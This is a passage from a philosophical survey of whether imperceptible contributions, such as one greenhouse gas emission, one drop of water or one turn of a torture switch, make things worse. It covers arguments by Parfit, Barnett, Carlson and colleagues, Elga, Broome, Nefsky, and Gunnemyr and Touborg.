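In a later paper, Ewan Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong gave a different argument, which Vance (2025) quotes with approval in *Against Sinnott-Armstrong*. Oil is slimy, but a single molecule of oil does not cause part of the sliminess. Similarly, they say, single molecules of greenhouse gas do not cause parts of dangerous climate impacts, and only larger groups of molecules increase those impacts. They also compare the drive to plucking a single hair, which makes no difference to whether someone is bald.

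Chappell accuses Sinnott-Armstrong of generalising from an unrepresentative first increment in a series. One molecule of oil isn't slimy, but we can't infer from this what one more molecule does to a film that is almost slimy. A lawn may recover by the day after one person crosses it, while the same footsteps could kill grass that is already worn thin. Suppose a thousand equal emissions cause harm that rises with the square of their number. The first then causes a millionth of the total harm, and the last causes 1,999 times as much as the first.

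This is a good objection to the argument about oil, but not to everything Sinnott-Armstrong's defenders say. Vance compares burning a gallon of fuel with adding one drop to a flood that is a metre deep and covers more than 40 times the area of Vatican City. The flood is already there, so the drop isn't a first increment, but Vance still thinks it does no harm.

The drop is the same fraction of the flood as the fuel's carbon dioxide is of the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, but climate change does far more harm than the flood. If the flood killed a thousand people who would each have lived another 80 years, one drop's proportional share would be less than a hundredth of a second of life. Climate change affects the whole world for centuries. Nye reports John Nolt's estimate that an average American's lifetime emissions, about 1,840 tonnes, will cause the death or severe suffering of one or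 two people. Avram Hiller used the lower figure to calculate that the share of a 40-kilometre Sunday drive, which emits 14.1 kilograms, is 5.37 hours of one person's life.

Hiller's figure is an average, and it equals the drive's expected difference only if the drive is as likely as any other emission of its size to make a difference. Budolfson denies that it could make one, because if a single drive took the atmosphere past a dangerous threshold, other people's emissions would have done so an instant later anyway. John Broome answers that the atmosphere is chaotic, so even an instant's difference in timing might change where a storm strikes or how severe it is. Nefsky thinks such effects cancel out, since the change is as likely to prevent harm as to cause it. Christopher Morgan-Knapp and Charles Goodman disagree, because the drive adds heat to the atmosphere and so makes harmful weather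 slightly more likely. Nefsky accepts that a drive could make a difference if emissions peaked just as the atmosphere reached a threshold, because other people's emissions would not then take it past the threshold a moment later, but she considers this very unlikely.

These are disagreements about causes and probabilities, not about vague words. Bernward Gesang argues that small emissions may be unable to make a difference. As Nye interprets him, the laws of nature might not settle whether a flood would have happened without a particular drive. But how bad the flood would be is a separate question, and one can still weight its badness by its probability.

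"Dangerous climate change" is a vague phrase, but if we knew the temperature everywhere, and every flooded house and failed harvest, we would not need it to know how badly people had fared. Hedden suggests that even then there may be no exact way to weigh the benefits and harms of a little extra warming, which makes some people more comfortable and others less so. The world with a tiny increase in emissions might therefore be on a par with the world without it, however precisely we described the weather.

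### Why pain is different

The test's result is least clear for the torture machine. Suppose we know the current at every level, how fast each of the victim's nerves fires, and everything he would say. We can still ask how much he suffers at level 499, and whether he suffers more than at level 498.

The lake case seemed clear because we can count the fish, and fish are close to what matters, since the villagers need them. The current in the machine is not bad in itself, and would hurt nobody if the victim were unplugged. So if only felt differences matter, as Kagan holds, we can't infer from the rising current that the harm rises too. To treat the pain as a graded harm, we have to show that the feeling itself grows in small amounts.

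Chappell thinks that although "in pain" is vague, how much a state hurts is a matter of degree, and that is what we care about. Hedden agrees, and is sympathetic to the philosopher Andrew Bacon's stronger claim that it is irrational to care about anything vague for its own sake. On this view, someone who worries about going bald should care about how many hairs he has, where they are and how people react to him, but not about whether he counts as bald.

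The comparison with baldness helps less than it seems to, because everyone agrees that the number of hairs underlying "bald" is precise, but whether the amount of pain underlying "in pain" is precise is the point in dispute. Hedden himself allows that it may be indeterminate at each level whether the victim's state is exactly as painful as at the level before.

Chappell's general argument doesn't settle the matter either. If the world is precise in all fundamental respects, that guarantees precise amounts of pain only if pain is itself fundamental. Perhaps "how much it hurts" is a high-level description of what billions of nerve cells are doing, much as "heap" describes grains of sand, and so could be vague too. Chappell would then have to say that what really matters is some more exact fact about the brain, which is hard to believe if pain is bad because of how it feels.

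Nye, by contrast, thinks it may be indeterminate whether one level feels worse than the next. He cites Parfit's comparison of an hour of intense pain with milder pain of different durations. A minute of the milder pain is clearly less bad than the intense hour, and three years of it are clearly worse, but it seems incredible that some exact number of milliseconds would make the two equally bad. This is good evidence that pains are not always precisely comparable, but weaker evidence about the torture machine, where neighbouring levels differ only in intensity.

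A sensation may also get stronger without getting worse. The commenter on Chappell's post suggested that someone might feel slightly more pain without minding it more, and so without suffering more. If that can happen, even a perfect measure of the victim's sensations would not show whether one more switch made him worse off. A convincing argument that it did could not rely on measuring his pain.

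## Arguments that imperceptible contributions make things worse

Parfit accepted that a pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing, because the only alternative he saw in the water-cart case was to deny that "at least as bad as" is transitive for pains. But Kagan's doubt about unfelt pain is hard to dismiss, and to answer it Parfit has to say that people can be wrong about how much they are suffering. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, agrees with him that we should not ignore imperceptible effects on large numbers of people, but thinks that admitting such errors undermines his appeal to transitivity. If sufferers can misjudge their own pain, it is unclear how anyone could know that "at least as bad as" is transitive for pains.

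People misjudge lengths too, and nobody concludes that "at least as long as" might not be transitive. But we can check a length with a better ruler, and we have no better way to measure pain than to ask the person in it. So the objection doesn't refute Parfit, but it makes it easier to give up transitivity instead of accepting unfelt pain.

Shrader-Frechette also thinks pain is a poor model for most harms. A person can damage someone's interests without the victim knowing, or expose people to a dangerous chemical in painless doses. Shrader-Frechette would judge such acts by how much they raise people's risk. That works well for pollution, but it doesn't help with thirst in the desert or the torture machine, where only suffering is at stake.

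### A free pint of water

Barnett's argument about these harder cases doesn't depend on what anyone can notice. In his version of the water cart, 10,000 people each have a pint to be shared among 10,000 thirsty men, so one pint gives each man one extra drop. Barnett argues against what he calls No Small Improvement, the principle that adding or removing a single drop cannot make a person's suffering better or worse. If that were true, he argues, we could often relieve someone's suffering without making anyone worse off, just by moving water around.

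Suppose 10,000 travellers each have a one-pint canteen, but there are only 5,000 pints of water to share. The water is distributed in a way that relieves as much suffering as any other. At least 5,000 canteens must contain some water, because none holds more than a pint. If we take one drop from each of those, nobody suffers more, by No Small Improvement. But the drops add up to at least half a pint, which would help a traveller who is still thirsty, so the original distribution wasn't the best. Barnett concedes that a defender can avoid this contradiction by saying that suffering is too imprecise for any distribution to count as best.

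His staircase argument does not depend on there being a best distribution. The travellers come upon 10,000 steps with a canteen on each, and one traveller stands on each step. The lowest canteen holds one drop, the next holds two, and so on up to the top one, which holds 10,000 drops, a full pint. Just before they drink, the traveller at the bottom suggests that everybody else move down one step so that she can go to the top.

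She would gain 9,999 drops, and each of the 9,999 others would lose one. If one drop never matters, the move hurts nobody and spares her a terrible thirst. Yet every step still has one traveller, and every canteen holds as much as it did before. Barnett lets us imagine that the travellers are clones who all feel thirst in the same way. The argument then runs as follows.

1. Adding or removing one drop never changes how much a person suffers.
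2. The traveller who goes from the bottom to the top suffers much less.
3. If one person suffers less and nobody else's suffering changes, total suffering falls.
4. So the move reduces total suffering.
5. But the same canteens go to the same number of identical people, so total suffering stays the same.
6. Lines 4 and 5 conflict, so at least one of lines 1, 2, 3 and 5 is false.

Barnett rejects line 1. He finds it hard to see how anyone could deny line 3, and line 2 is part of the story.

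Gunnemyr points out a problem with accepting line 4 but rejecting line 5, which some readers may want to do because one person gets a pint and the rest lose only a drop. The travellers could repeat the move. After 10,000 moves everyone would be back on the step where they started, with the same canteen, yet each move would supposedly have reduced the suffering to come.

Carlson, Jedenheim Edling and Johansson (2021), in *The Significance of Tiny Contributions*, raise the same problem with only three people. They suppose, for simplicity, that one drop makes no difference to a person's suffering but two drops do. The three travellers, here called Ann, Ben and Cal, rotate through the three lowest steps.

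| | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangement 1 | 3 drops | 2 drops | 1 drop |
| Arrangement 2 | 2 drops | 1 drop | 3 drops |
| Arrangement 3 | 1 drop | 3 drops | 2 drops |

Going from arrangement 1 to arrangement 2 gives Cal two more drops and takes one from each of the others, so by line 3 there is less suffering in arrangement 2. For the same reason there is less in 3 than in 2, and less in 1 than in 3, which makes the ranking circular. Some philosophers defend circular rankings, but thirst is the only consideration here, and the well-known examples, as Carlson and colleagues note, involve two considerations that conflict.

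The three-person case also yields a stronger result. The same circle appears with any three amounts of water where the smallest and middle amounts leave a person suffering equally, the middle and largest do too, but the largest leaves her suffering less than the smallest. So if line 3 is true and total suffering can't go round in a circle, equal suffering must be transitive. Kagan's short argument depended on something like this, and his critics would not accept it. Transitivity implies that whenever a larger amount of water relieves someone more than a smaller one, adding some single drop in between also relieves her. If 100 drops help a thirsty person even slightly, then adding one of them, perhaps the 78th, must help her too.

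### Whether a group can suffer more when no member does

Carlson and colleagues also suggest how to resist all this. When 9,999 travellers each lose a drop, perhaps no individual suffers more but the group does. The group's extra suffering could cancel out the relief of the traveller at the top, leaving the total unchanged, as it should be. Line 3 would then be false, because it considers only individuals. (Elga cites Martin Montminy (2022), along with Carlson and colleagues, for challenges to principles like line 3.)

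Some mental states do seem to work this way. Suppose Alice and Bob each understand the same three aspects of the university system. If Alice forgets one and learns a fourth, neither understands more than before, but together they do. Or suppose a committee is confused because its members hold clashing views. If one member becomes more certain of her view, the committee may become more confused, although no member does.

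In both examples, though, the change comes from how the members' states fit together, as when Alice's new knowledge complements Bob's. The travellers' thirsts do not combine like that, and if each of 9,999 people suffers exactly as before, it is hard to say where the extra suffering is. Carlson and colleagues reply that Barnett's supporters can't require that somebody feel the extra suffering, because unless they think people can perceive a single drop, they too must allow imperceptible changes in suffering. That is fair, but even an unnoticed pain belongs to someone. The group's extra suffering would belong to none of its members, and Carlson and colleagues do not suppose that a group has a mind of its own.

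The reply would also be little use to someone who wants to keep their pint. Gunnemyr observes that if a drop for each of 10,000 men relieves the group, then whoever pours in a pint relieves the group and so has a reason to pour it in. The reply offers more to a person at Kagan's machine, where there is one victim and no group. A thousand victims who each went up one level might suffer more as a group, while a single victim who did so suffered no more.

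Carlson and colleagues think the group reply still fails, because they can derive a contradiction without line 3. Suppose that 100 drops is the smallest amount that ever affects a person's suffering, and that Dee and Ed are the only people suffering.

| | Dee | Ed |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | 0 drops | 99 drops |
| Outcome 2 | 100 drops | 0 drops |
| Outcome 3 | 1 drop | 100 drops |

Between outcomes 1 and 2, Dee gains 100 drops and suffers less, while Ed loses 99 and suffers the same. With only two people, there is no group of losers to suffer collectively, so outcome 2 contains less suffering. Between outcomes 2 and 3, Ed gains 100 drops and Dee loses 99, so suffering falls again. Outcome 3 must therefore contain less suffering than outcome 1. But the only difference between outcomes 1 and 3 is that each person has one more drop. Someone who says that it takes 100 drops to help anybody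 can hardly say that giving two people one drop each helps them as a pair.

A defender may say that the limit is vague. To allow for this, Carlson and colleagues suppose that fewer than 90 drops clearly make no difference, more than 110 clearly do, and anything in between is indeterminate. If each person in turn gains 111 drops while the other loses 89, each ends up with 22 more, and their combined gain of 44 drops is still too small to help. However, the argument fails if the vague range is wide. When the smallest amount that clearly helps is about twice the largest that clearly doesn't, the combined gain might help the pair. For real thirst, the range could easily be that wide. Gunnemyr makes a related objection, that the argument depends on triangulation always working.

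Another response is that neighbouring levels of suffering are on a par, so that a person with one more drop suffers neither less nor exactly as much. Line 3 then never applies, because the suffering of the travellers who move down no longer counts as unchanged. Carlson and colleagues object that this gives up the idea that made No Small Improvement attractive, that one drop leaves the suffering the same.

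### What follows for one pint

Barnett concludes that the travellers will suffer more if one person keeps back a pint. The staircase argument does not support this because, as Carlson and colleagues point out, it shows only that at least one drop in the series makes a difference. Suppose that only every 50th drop relieves anyone. A pint that raises each man's share from 120 drops to 121 then relieves nobody. On the staircase argument, the water cart is a triggering case, so the reason to contribute depends on the probability of supplying a drop that makes a difference.

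Montminy holds that in a range of cases it is indeterminate whether a drop makes any difference. This position lies between Barnett's and the view that tiny contributions never matter. It is compatible with the claim that some drop in the series must matter, as long as nobody has to say which, but not with Barnett's claim about every pint.

Even if one drop does relieve suffering, a thinly spread benefit may count for less than a concentrated one. A pint for one desperate person seems to matter more than a drop for each of 10,000 people, even if the two relieve equal amounts of suffering. Barnett finds this view appealing but uses the staircase to raise a problem for it. Suppose a traveller and an empty canteen are added below the lowest step. The travellers could stand in alphabetical order, with Aaron at the top and Zoe at the bottom, or everyone else could move down one step and let Zoe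 go to the top. If concentrated help counts for more, Zoe's full pint outweighs the drop that each of the others loses. The second arrangement would then be better, even though it differs from the first only in who stands on which step.

A theory by the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve could explain the preference for Zoe. It holds that a weak claim can compete with a strong one only if the person with the weak claim would be permitted to satisfy it instead of the strong one. No traveller may take a drop for herself if doing so deprives someone else of a pint, so the other travellers' claims can't compete. But if we could choose any arrangement, the theory would no longer support choosing Zoe's, and Barnett leaves the question open. An act consequentialist who counts only total suffering has no reason to discount the drops.

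### Elga's two lotteries

Elga turns the staircase into an argument about one victim by replacing the travellers with possible outcomes of a lottery. With only one victim, nobody can reply that a group suffers more. A simple version uses a machine with four levels, from painless level 0 to horrible level 3. Assume No Threshold, the claim that no level is worse than the one below it. A fair draw will select one of three tickets, and someone must choose which of two lotteries the victim faces.

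| Ticket drawn | Low lottery | High lottery | High lottery, tickets relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 3 |
| 2 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 1 |
| 3 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 2 |

1. Whichever ticket comes up, the High lottery puts the victim exactly one level above the Low lottery. By No Threshold, the victim is never worse off with High.
2. If only one person's well-being is at stake, and an act leaves that person no worse off in any possible situation, the act is permissible. Elga calls this principle Permissible. So choosing High is permissible.
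3. If it is permissible to subject a victim to one prospect rather than another, the first is not worse for the victim than the second. Elga calls this Harm. So High is not worse than Low.
4. Both lotteries give a one-third chance of level 1 and a one-third chance of level 2. The only difference is that Low's remaining third is a chance of no pain, and High's is a chance of horrible pain.
5. Swapping a chance of one outcome for an equal chance of a much worse one, and leaving the other chances as they were, makes a prospect worse. Elga calls this Worsen. So High is worse than Low.
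6. Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other. Given Harm and Worsen, No Threshold and Permissible cannot both be true.

The full machine has 1,001 levels, so the draw has 1,000 tickets. The Low lottery gives the victim a level from 0 to 999, and the High lottery gives a level from 1 to 1,000. Both include a 1 in 1,000 chance of each level from 1 to 999. The only difference is that Low has a 1 in 1,000 chance of level 0, which is no discomfort, while High has the same chance of level 1,000, which is the worst.

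A victim faces these same prospects if the number of other people who flip their switches is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 999. Leaving your switch off gives him the Low lottery, and flipping it gives him the High one. The expected-difference formula also implies that flipping is wrong here, but only if every middle level has a definite amount of harm. In Elga's comparison, the middle levels cancel however bad they are, because both lotteries give them the same chances.

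A defender of No Threshold has to reject one of the other premises. The case stipulates that level 1,000 is much worse than level 0, so that premise can't be disputed. Harm is almost as hard to reject, because rejecting it means saying that it is permissible to give a victim a worse prospect when nobody benefits.

Elga supports Worsen with a lottery example. Suppose you have a ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning a billion dollars, and officials offer to exchange it for one with a one-in-a-million chance of a year of extreme discomfort. You should refuse, even if both tickets also carried the same chances of various other prizes, and even if those prizes were too strange to compare with one another or their ranking were circular.

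Someone who believes in circular rankings might still insist on comparing the lotteries ticket by ticket. The last column of the table shows that, after the relabelling, High matches Low on tickets 2 and 3 but is much worse on ticket 1. Before the relabelling, No Threshold implied that High was not worse on any ticket. The defender must therefore hold that it matters which number is printed on a ticket in a fair draw, which is hard to justify to the person who is about to suffer the result.

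Permissible is easier to doubt, especially for people who think options can be on a par. If neighbouring levels are on a par, High may be a worse gamble even though it is not worse on any ticket. Hedden accepts that parity could produce a series in which no step is worse than the last, but argues that on one attractive theory of decision-making, consequentialism still generally forbids flipping the switch in such cases. However, anyone who rejects Permissible must also give up the no-difference argument, which relies on it. That is enough for Elga, who set out to refute the excuse. Philosophers such as Nefsky, who believe in nontriggering cases but do not think they excuse anyone, can accept his proof and keep No Threshold.

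The proof also avoids Nefsky's complaint about sorites arguments, because it never carries a description such as "painless" from one level to the next. It doesn't identify a harmful step either. If Permissible is true, then not every step is harmless, but Elga notes that on some views of vagueness this can be true even if no statement of the form "level 500 is worse than level 499" is true. Supervaluationism is one such view.

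### Broome's argument against denialism

In *Against Denialism* (2019), summarized in his *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024* (2024), Broome answers philosophers who deny that one person's greenhouse gas emissions do any harm. He argues that each person's emissions may do harm and certainly do expected harm. His arguments concern both the climate and harms that seem too small to notice.

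The argument about small harms builds on Parfit's, and Gunnemyr lists three assumptions behind it. The first is that when neither of two pains is clearly worse, this is because "worse" is vague, not because the pains are incommensurate. The second is that supervaluationism is the correct theory of vagueness, and the third is that every sharpening of "worse" ranks all the pains completely. On these assumptions, since the last pain in the series is clearly worse than the first, at least one step must make the pain worse on every sharpening, so No Threshold is false.

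Broome's *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* uses shades of red to illustrate the thinking behind the first of these assumptions. Some colours are definitely redder than a given colour, and others definitely aren't. A borderline colour falls into neither group, but it isn't definitely equally red either. Pains that seem impossible to rank might be borderline in the same way. People who think neighbouring pains can be on a par will deny this, so they won't accept that every sharpening ranks all the pains. Gunnemyr prefers Barnett's staircase because it assumes much less.

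Broome's argument about the climate relies on expected harm, as *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"* (Bakshi, 2023) explains. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, Broome thinks a Sunday drive is certain to have some good or bad effects, and is about as likely to do good as harm. But extra emissions do harm on average, and he calculates the drive's expected harm from the social cost of carbon, an estimate of that average.

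In another paper, Broome tentatively estimates that an average American's emissions shorten other people's lives by six or seven years in total if the world responds very weakly to climate change, and by about half a year if it responds moderately strongly. He also thinks the harm from cumulative emissions is roughly proportional to their quantity. This proportionality matters because Budolfson and others deny that one act's expected harm must equal the average.

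Broome adds that if each drive did no expected harm, all the drives together would do none, because zeros add up to zero. This argument alone will not persuade anyone who believes in nontriggering cases, since they deny that a large harm has to be the sum of the differences made by single acts. The supervaluationist argument gives them a reason to reconsider, because on every sharpening the harm occurs at particular steps.

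Bakshi objects that Broome's reasoning would forbid breathing. A person breathes out about a kilogram of carbon dioxide a day, so on that reasoning anyone who could comfortably skip a breath every other day ought to do so. The usual answer is that the carbon in our breath came recently from plants, which took it from the air. Bakshi thinks Broome cannot give this answer because only expected harm matters on Broome's view. But the answer does concern expected harm, because if breathing adds no carbon to the atmosphere on balance, it causes no extra warming and the social cost of carbon does not apply to it.

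Bakshi also argues that staying at home disturbs the atmosphere too, so a parallel argument would make both driving and staying at home wrong. This seems to mistake the source of the expected harm. Chaos makes the results of either choice unpredictable, but it does not make bad weather more likely than good. The drive does expected harm because it causes more warming than staying at home, so a parallel argument can't show that staying at home is wrong.

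### What each argument needs

The arguments differ in what they ask a defender of harmless steps to accept, and in how much the defender loses by refusing.

| Argument | Main assumptions | Conclusion | A possible reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's water cart | "At least as bad as" is transitive for pains | Pain can change by an amount the sufferer does not notice | Give up transitivity |
| Barnett's staircase | Total suffering falls if one person suffers less and nobody else's suffering changes | Some single drop changes a person's suffering | Groups can suffer more when no member does |
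| Dee and Ed, from Carlson and colleagues | Total suffering cannot go round in a circle, and a few drops do not help two people as a pair | Some single drop changes a person's suffering | The range of amounts that might help is too wide |
| Elga's lotteries | Swapping no pain for an equal chance of horrible pain makes a prospect worse | The no-difference argument is unsound | Keep No Threshold and give up the excuse |
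| Broome's argument about pain | Supervaluationism, with a complete ranking of pains on every sharpening | Some step makes things worse, though perhaps no particular one does | Neighbouring pains are on a par |

Each of these conclusions concerns a whole series of steps, and none of the arguments rules out that the harm comes at steps other than the 451st. Someone who knows that exactly 450 other people have flipped their switches could therefore accept every conclusion and still maintain that flipping the 451st does no harm. That person faces no lottery over which step is theirs, so any reason against flipping the switch would have to come from something other than the chance of making the victim worse off.

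## Reasons that do not depend on making a difference

Several philosophers think that a person who knows that exactly 450 others will flip their switches still has a reason not to flip hers. They think an act can be connected with a harm in morally important ways even if the harm would be just as bad without it, but they disagree about what the connection is. The Harmless Torturers are a useful test because most people are sure that each torturer acts wrongly but much less sure why.

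### Belonging to a harmful set

Parfit began with a case that involves no vagueness. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, yet surely both act wrongly. Parfit concluded that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. The torturers' acts together put a thousand people in agony, so on this principle each torturer acts wrongly.

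This differs from giving each member of a group an equal share of the result, the method that wrongly credited the fifth of Kagan's rescuers with five lives. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, discusses Parfit's own example of the mistake. You can join three people in saving a hundred miners, or you can save ten other people by yourself. If you don't join the three, somebody else will, and the miners will survive. If you count equal shares, you get credit for 25 lives by joining, so you would join and leave the ten to die for nothing. Petersson adds that someone can reject this arithmetic and still think taking part has some moral weight, as long as it weighs less than the ten lives.

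To apply Parfit's principle, we need to know which acts belong to the set. He proposed that the people who together do the harm are the smallest group such that, if they had all acted differently, nobody would have suffered it. With two shooters, that group is both of them. Suppose, though, that all thousand switches on Kagan's machine are on, and the victim would be free of pain with 100 or fewer. Any 900 people could have spared him, so there are a vast number of smallest groups and no reason to pick one over another. If the point where pain begins is vague, so is the size of these groups. Spiekermann reports a related objection by Bart Gruzalski and Mike Otsuka, that Parfit's account assumes both that some set of contributions does the most good and that adding or removing one contribution makes no difference. Parfit withdrew one of his more detailed principles in response to Gruzalski.

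Petersson thinks the set of acts does not explain why each shot is wrong. Parfit counts an act as harming someone only if that person is worse off than he would have been without it. If the two people had not both fired, one of them might still have done so, and the man would have died anyway. So by Parfit's test, it isn't clear that even the two shots together harm him. Petersson suggests instead that each shot is wrong because it starts a process that will kill the man unless something else kills him first. He calls this a causal tendency, by which he means something happening in the particular case, as when ice begins to give way under a skater, and not how acts of that kind usually turn out.

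A causal tendency can link people who have nothing else in common. When the cod stock off Newfoundland collapsed, each crew's catch may well have made no difference to how fast the cod disappeared. The crews did not belong to a single organisation or share a plan. Petersson argues that if a particular crew did something wrong, it must be because of how its fishing was connected with the collapse.

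A referee gave Petersson a difficult case, in which one of the two bullets also saves a third person's life. On Petersson's account, there is still a reason not to fire that bullet, even though the victim will die anyway. He accepts this and says that saving the third person outweighs that reason.

The torturers may be a harder case for Petersson. He prefers to say that each turn of the switch harms the victims imperceptibly. For people who reserve "harm" for what a victim can feel, he says each turn is wrong because it contributes causally to pain the victims do feel. But either bullet in the shooting case was enough to kill, whereas one turn of a switch would never hurt anyone by itself, so it is less clear what a turn tends towards.

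Wieland and van Oeveren propose a simpler test. You take part in causing a harm if your act adds to the underlying magnitude and the harm occurs because enough other people add to it too. Every torturer passes this test, since every turn raises the current. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, offers a counterexample. Dr. Evil and his henchman are opening the locks on a canal to drown Austin Powers, who can't swim. You slip into the water to save him, and your body raises the level by an amount that could not possibly matter. By the proposed test, you are taking part in drowning him. Your reason to attempt the rescue would easily outweigh any reason this gave you to stay out of the water, but it is hard to believe that you have any such reason.

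Her example for good outcomes is a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars each and gives no change. Two people put in five dollars and ten dollars, which buys three bars for two starving hikers. A third person has only a quarter, which isn't enough to buy another bar. By the same test, this person still has a moral reason to put it in, because doing so would make them part of the group that feeds the hikers.

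Even if people had a reason to take part in this thin sense, someone with a pint of water could satisfy it by giving one drop and keeping the rest. If everyone did that, the men in the desert would stay thirsty. Nefsky concludes that a contribution has to be of some use.

### Helping without deciding the outcome

Nefsky thinks an act can help even if it makes no difference. On her view, an act helps when it makes a causal contribution that isn't superfluous, and you have a reason to act if your act could help. The quarter is superfluous, but a pint of water isn't if it is still open whether the men will get enough, because it makes progress towards their relief. Likewise, a turn of the torturers' switch makes progress towards agony, so there is a reason against it even if nobody would have felt any better without it.

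To show why openness matters, Nefsky changes the story. Bill Gates has set up a perfectly reliable machine that will fill the cart after everyone has decided what to give, so the men's relief is certain. Nefsky has no clear intuition that anyone should still give a pint, but she thinks there must be less reason to give one than in the original case. Wieland and van Oeveren's account can't explain this contrast, because a pint adds as much to the cart in both cases.

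The notion of progress is the weak point. A critic can ask how a pint makes progress towards relieving suffering if it relieves nobody. Saying that it brings people closer to the amount they need only shows progress in supplying water. Nefsky can reply that progress towards most goals works this way. For example, a student who learns one more word of Russian is nearer to speaking it, even if no conversation goes any better that day.

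Gunnemyr and Touborg (2022), in *Reasons for action*, give another kind of counterexample. You and Sally are on a game show, on opposite sides of a wall. At a signal, each of you either raises a hand or keeps it down. If you both do the same thing, you each win a million dollars. Otherwise, you both win nothing. You both raise your hands and win. If you had kept yours down, you would both have won nothing. But Sally might have kept hers down, and then keeping yours down would have helped. So on Nefsky's view, you had a reason to keep your hand down as well as a reason to raise it.

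This counts against Nefsky only if the question is what you had reason to do given all the facts, including what Sally did, which is how Gunnemyr and Touborg mean it. For someone who can't see over the wall, it seems right that the reasons for each choice are equally strong.

In a second counterexample, the philosopher Fanciullo replaces the other 9,999 people who have water to give with mechanisms. According to Gunnemyr and Touborg, Nefsky's view then gives you no reason either to add your pint or to keep it. Fanciullo still feels, though a little less strongly than in the original case, that you can help. It is hard to see why it should matter to the thirsty men whether the rest of their water comes from people or mechanisms.

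### Making a harm more secure

Gunnemyr and Touborg measure progress by the security of an outcome, a concept from Touborg's theory of causation. If an outcome occurs, its security is the distance to the nearest relevant possibility in which it doesn't. If it doesn't occur, its security is the distance to the nearest relevant possibility in which it does, expressed as a negative number. The relevant possibilities include every combination of the choices open to the people involved, so in simple cases the distance is the number of people who would have to choose differently.

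On this account, you have a reason to do one thing rather than another if it makes a better outcome more secure and a worse one less secure. Suppose two engineers notice a fault in a nuclear reactor and each presses a button. Either button alone would shut the reactor down safely, so neither press makes a difference to the outcome. But when both engineers press, a disaster would have happened only if both had acted differently, whereas if just one had pressed, it would have taken only that one person acting differently. Each press therefore makes the safe shutdown more secure, so each engineer has a reason to press.

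For a harm that arrives all at once, at switch number c, the security of the harm with k switches on is

- k − c + 1, if k is at least c;
- −(c − k), if k is less than c.

Turning one more switch raises this number by 1, or by 2 if that switch brings about the harm. So a torturer has a reason not to turn his switch however many others turn theirs. Gunnemyr adds that each turn is one of the many causes of the victims' pain, on a theory of causation that does not require a cause to make a difference to whether its effect occurs.

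Vagueness doesn't change this result. In a water cart case with 10,000 donors, suppose that 6,000 others give their pints. On one sharpening, the men's suffering is fully relieved once the cart holds 9,000 pints. Full relief would then require 2,999 more people to give their pints if you give yours, and 3,000 if you don't. The numbers differ on other sharpenings, but on every one your pint brings full relief one person closer. Gunnemyr and Touborg conclude that it is simply true that your pint makes relief more secure. They reach the same conclusion if vagueness is ignorance of a sharp boundary.

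The account is most useful where expected difference gives no clear answer. On the invented machine with the vague cutoff, when exactly 150 other people flip their switches, one more switch does harm on some sharpenings but not on others. However, it makes the harm more secure on every sharpening. For example, the security of the harm rises from 31 to 32 if the cutoff is at 120, and from −30 to −29 if the cutoff is at 180.

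Gunnemyr and Touborg know that intuitions about these cases waver, so they support their verdicts with the principle that if everyone acts as they have reason to act, given all the facts, the result will be the best one they could have reached together. When nobody gives any water, somebody must therefore have ignored a reason to give, and since all the donors are in the same position, they all did. The principle is attractive, but it won't persuade someone who accepts the no-difference argument and so already believes that agony can result from a thousand choices even if none of them is blameworthy.

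*Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy*, a 2026 paper in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, extends the account to nontriggering cases in which the facts themselves are unsettled. In such cases it may be indeterminate whether a given total is harmful, or whether one more contribution plays any causal role. The paper defends a reason to refrain from acts that make a harm more secure, even if those acts neither determine whether the harm occurs nor straightforwardly affect its probability.

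How well this works probably depends on the kind of indeterminacy. If Barnes and Williams are right that there are several precise ways for an indeterminate world to be, one more switch would make the harm more secure in each of them, just as it does on each sharpening. If there are no precise ways for the world to be, it is less clear how to count the steps between the actual situation and the harm.

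The account's hardest cases concern which possibilities are relevant. Spiekermann imagines a torturer who arrives after the other 999 have turned their switches. Their choices are no longer open, so the only possibilities left seem to be 999 turns and 1,000 turns. If those are equally painful, the security account gives him no reason not to turn his switch, which Spiekermann thinks is right. But the torturer would have had a reason to refrain if he had acted at the same moment as the others, and a short delay seems too minor to make that difference.

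The account may also imply that people have reasons they do not have. If everyone in a city walked down the same quiet street at once, people would be crushed. Nefsky uses this example against Wieland and van Oeveren, but it is a problem for this account too, because each person who walks down the street brings the crush one person closer. Gunnemyr and Touborg could reply that the rest of the city is not involved in the situation, or that the reason is too weak to matter. The first reply requires a rule about who is involved, and the second requires an account of how strong these reasons are.

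### Whether security is expected difference renamed

An act that makes a harm more secure often makes it more probable too, so one might suspect that security is just expected difference under another name. Acts that increase one do usually increase the other. If turning more switches never reduces the pain, at least one additional switch would increase it, and a torturer thinks that any number of others might act, then turning the switch raises both the security of the harm and the expected harm.

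But they differ once he knows more. Suppose all the harm arrives at the 500th switch. One more switch then makes a large expected difference if exactly 499 others flip and none if exactly 450 do, but security rises by 2 in the first case and by 1 in the second. Security depends on how many choices would have to change, regardless of how likely they are to change, so a very unlikely possibility can count as much as a realistic one.

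They also differ in cases with no tiny effects. Bernard Williams described a chemist, George, who can take a job developing chemical weapons. If he refuses, another scientist will certainly take it and do the same work. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, points out that taking the job is therefore expected to make no difference, although the job itself matters a great deal. He thinks such cases are common in markets. Under a cap-and-trade scheme, for instance, if one firm cuts its emissions, another may buy the permits it no longer needs.

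If the rival's choice is a relevant possibility, George makes the weapons research more secure by taking the job, because two people rather than one would then have to refuse before the work stopped. So the security account gives him a reason to refuse, even though the expected difference he would make gives him none.

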